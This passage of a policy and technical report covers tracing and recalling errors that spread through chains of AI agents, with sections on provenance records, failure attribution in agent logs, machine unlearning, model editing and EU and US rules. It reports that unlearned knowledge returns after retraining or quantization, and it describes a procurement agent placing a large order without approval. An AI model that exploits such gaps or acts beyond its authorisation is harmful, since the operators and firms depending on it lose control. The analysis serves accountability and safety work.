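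The microRNA review concludes that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. That doesn't follow from its figures, because a running total can only rise, and a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to be cited before retraction. A fairer comparison uses equal periods before and after retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* cites a study that did this for 250 papers and found that citations fell for 240 of them. Some of that decline would have happened anyway as the papers aged.

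Retraction therefore probably reduces new use but doesn't end it. Labeling retractions more prominently may not help much. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found no significant difference in later citations between papers with "retraction" in the title and those without.

Citing a retracted paper isn't always a mistake, since an author may be criticising it. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined whether works citing an article that fraudulently linked vaccination to autism mentioned its retraction. *The Lancet* partially retracted the article in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. Only 38% of the works that cited it between 2005 and 2010 noted the partial retraction. From 2011 to 2018, 72% noted the partial or full retraction, and in 2018 alone, 54 of 61 did.

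Scientific papers list their sources, an advantage that most AI chains lack. Some reference managers use those lists to compare a user's library with a database of retractions and warn the user about any matches. An agent could check its inputs in the same way before using them, but only if they carry identifiers it can look up.

### Lists of components

In December 2021, engineers learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Companies struggled to find which of their products contained Log4j because it was often built into other components. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

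A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. With up-to-date lists for all its products, a company can find a faulty component by searching for its name. The lists are less useful to the component's maker, who needs a list of every product that contains it. Nobody can compile that unless the component's users share their own lists.

An AI bill of materials lists the models and datasets behind a product along with its software. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software lists, now have fields for these. Such a list could show a company which of its products rely on a model with a known fault, so it is most useful against correlated failures. It wouldn't record that a particular forecast went into a particular purchase plan. It would probably also have missed react-codeshift, because the command was in a text file of instructions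 and no program declared the package as a component. There seems to be no published measurement of how much these lists speed up an AI recall.

### Signed records

Provenance records can help trace individual outputs. A program computes a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if even one character in the file changes, and the file's maker signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If each record also lists the fingerprints of the file's inputs, an investigator can trace a wrong forecast forward to the purchase plan and then to the orders.

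A signature doesn't make a statement true. The forecasting agent could have put a valid signature on its figure of 105,000. The fingerprint identifies only exact copies, so it wouldn't match the Japanese translation of the skill file. Records attached to a file often get lost when someone copies the text or uploads the file to a site that removes them. Xie and colleagues' screening layer keeps a record of confirmed claims, but only for messages within one team of agents.

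To withdraw a signed item, its maker has to publish a notice that the item is no longer valid, and consumers have to check for such notices each time they use it. A consumer that checked the signature once and saved the result would keep accepting the item after it was withdrawn.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Before anyone can withdraw an error, they have to find where it started. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find that point from the logs of failed agent teams. They collected 184 logs from 127 systems and looked in each for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

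Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. They sometimes had to visit a website themselves to judge whether an agent had missed something on it.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in several ways. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, barely above the 12% expected from guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero for every method.

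Newer results are better but still too weak to rely on. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method with three language models, which found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the logs. They came within three steps in about 60%, but many of the logs have ten steps or fewer, so that range covers most of the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how errors pass between steps and finds the right step more often than the methods it was compared with. In all of these results, finding the step remained much harder than finding the agent.

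*ReCast* (2026) describes a better test set, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers planted one error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so the cause is known without relying on an expert's opinion. However, planted errors may differ from natural ones.

Knowing the right answer to the task makes the search easier. In Zhang and colleagues' automatically built teams, the step-by-step method found 25.5% of the decisive steps when it had the answer and 15.3% when it didn't. An operator investigating a real failure often won't have the answer, so *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution methods without it. The fault-finding method in *From Local Errors to System Failures* has a similar limitation, because it needs an undamaged run for comparison.

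These methods are more useful for finding patterns. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results for one team of agents, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That can help an operator decide where to put a check, but not which of last week's orders to cancel. In all these tests, the investigator had a complete log from a single system. In a chain that crosses several companies, each company has its own part of the log and may not want to share it.

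### Removing what a model has learned

If the error is in a model's weights, the most reliable fix is to retrain the model without the faulty text. For a leading model, that costs far too much to do for every error. Splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each reduces the cost, because a deletion then affects only one of them. But each model learns from less data, which makes this approach unattractive for large language models.

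Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted content. They often hide the content without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used such methods to stop models from producing a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. Accuracy on the rest returned to 88% of its original level.

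*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that compressing a model can also restore knowledge it was meant to forget. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their general abilities kept an average of 21% of that knowledge. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the models kept 83%. A customer who compresses a model could therefore bring back an error without knowing it had ever been there. Newer methods may be more robust, but a developer should test the compressed model as well as the original.

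A false fact is easier to correct in one respect, because the developer only has to replace it. Model editing changes a few weights so the model gives a new answer. However, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edited models often failed to update related facts. A model with a corrected figure for Boeing's costs might still repeat the wrong growth rate.

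For a single known error, a quicker fix is to filter the model's answers or add a line to its instructions, as OpenAI did with its instruction to Codex about goblins. Either fix works only in products that include it. A developer that has published a model's weights for download can release a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old copies.

### Who pays for a check that helps everyone?

Tracing and withdrawing an error costs more than catching it before release, but the producer, which is best placed to catch it, may have little reason to try. In the earlier example, a 5-cent check on an output with 200 consumers prevented $5.88 of expected losses. That is 2.9 cents per consumer, so no consumer acting alone would pay for the check. The producer could run it once for everyone, but would save money only if customers would otherwise complain, leave or sue.

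Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. The 200 consumers could split the cost at a fortieth of a cent each, but they would have to know about each other, and the producer may not know who they all are. Producers have a stronger incentive when failures are visible. In July 2024, it was clear which company's file had crashed the computers, but a company that loses money because of a wrong forecast may never find out which supplier's model misread the chart.

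### What current rules require

The European Commission's *Article 25* page places the EU AI Act's rules on suppliers among the duties for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A company that puts its own name on such a system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must normally cooperate and supply the necessary information. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt from that last duty, even though many systems in a chain can depend on one free package.

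These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to delay them, partly because technical standards were late. According to Data Protection Report (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Investigators would need a high-risk system's logs to trace an error, but the duty to keep those logs for at least six months is also delayed.

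Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, such as deaths or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and two for such a disruption. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Authorities must act within seven days of a report. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that their measures can include recalls.

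This reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date set by *Article 113*. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't start until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone has to report before then.

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes a definition of a serious incident that includes harm to which a system "directly or indirectly leads", so an error that passed through several other systems before hurting someone could count. However, the provider has to report the incident only if it finds a causal link to its own system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That may be hard to establish, because attribution methods are weak even with a full log. National authorities forward reports to the Commission, which could in principle notice that several incidents had a common source.

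Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

EU financial law comes closest to mapping these chains. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers. For critical functions, the register must also cover important subcontractors. European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that much of the sector depends on, and can then inspect them directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did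 not include OpenAI or Anthropic, though banks can use AI models through the cloud companies.

The United States relies on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with the White House. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. No date is set for the auditors to finish. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by then.

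| Rule | What it examines | Would it reveal a chain across organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | A provider and its direct suppliers | One link at a time |
| AI Act, Article 73 | One high-risk system after serious harm | Only if authorities connect separate reports |
| EU financial rules | Firms' suppliers and important subcontractors | Shared suppliers, but not the path of a particular error |
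| US commitments | One company and its models | No |

The American arrangement could change. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the task force may let the industry set up its own standards body. That body could collect incident reports from all its members, but nothing yet commits it to doing so.

### Should model providers carry the duty?

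The main argument for placing the duty on model providers is that it would cost less, since a provider can test a model once for all its customers. Only the provider can retrain the model or search its training data. It also receives complaints from many customers, so it may notice a pattern where each customer would see an isolated mistake. The few leading providers are also easier to supervise than millions of users. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that strong legal liability is necessary because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

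New EU product liability rules partly address this. From 9 December 2026, they cover newly sold software, including AI, and can make the maker of a faulty component liable. But only individuals can claim under them, so they would not help a manufacturer that had ordered ten times too much material.

The first argument against holding the provider liable is that it can't see the customer's order book and may not know that a forecast will trigger purchases without anyone's approval. The procurement agent's operator could have stopped the order with a simple size limit, and would have less reason to set one if the provider paid for every such loss. To limit its liability, a provider might monitor customers' work, which would mean reading confidential data, or refuse risky but useful customers, such as hospitals. Providers of downloadable models could do neither, because they don't control who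 uses them.

These objections are strong against making providers responsible for every loss, but much weaker against narrower duties. A provider can test for faults that would recur across many customers, keep a list of known faults, and notify everyone who uses its service when it finds another. The company that connects a model to purchasing or payments is better placed to limit those actions and keep the logs needed to reverse them. In the react-codeshift case, the npm registry could have protected everyone more easily than either group, but a duty limited to model providers would not have covered the registry.
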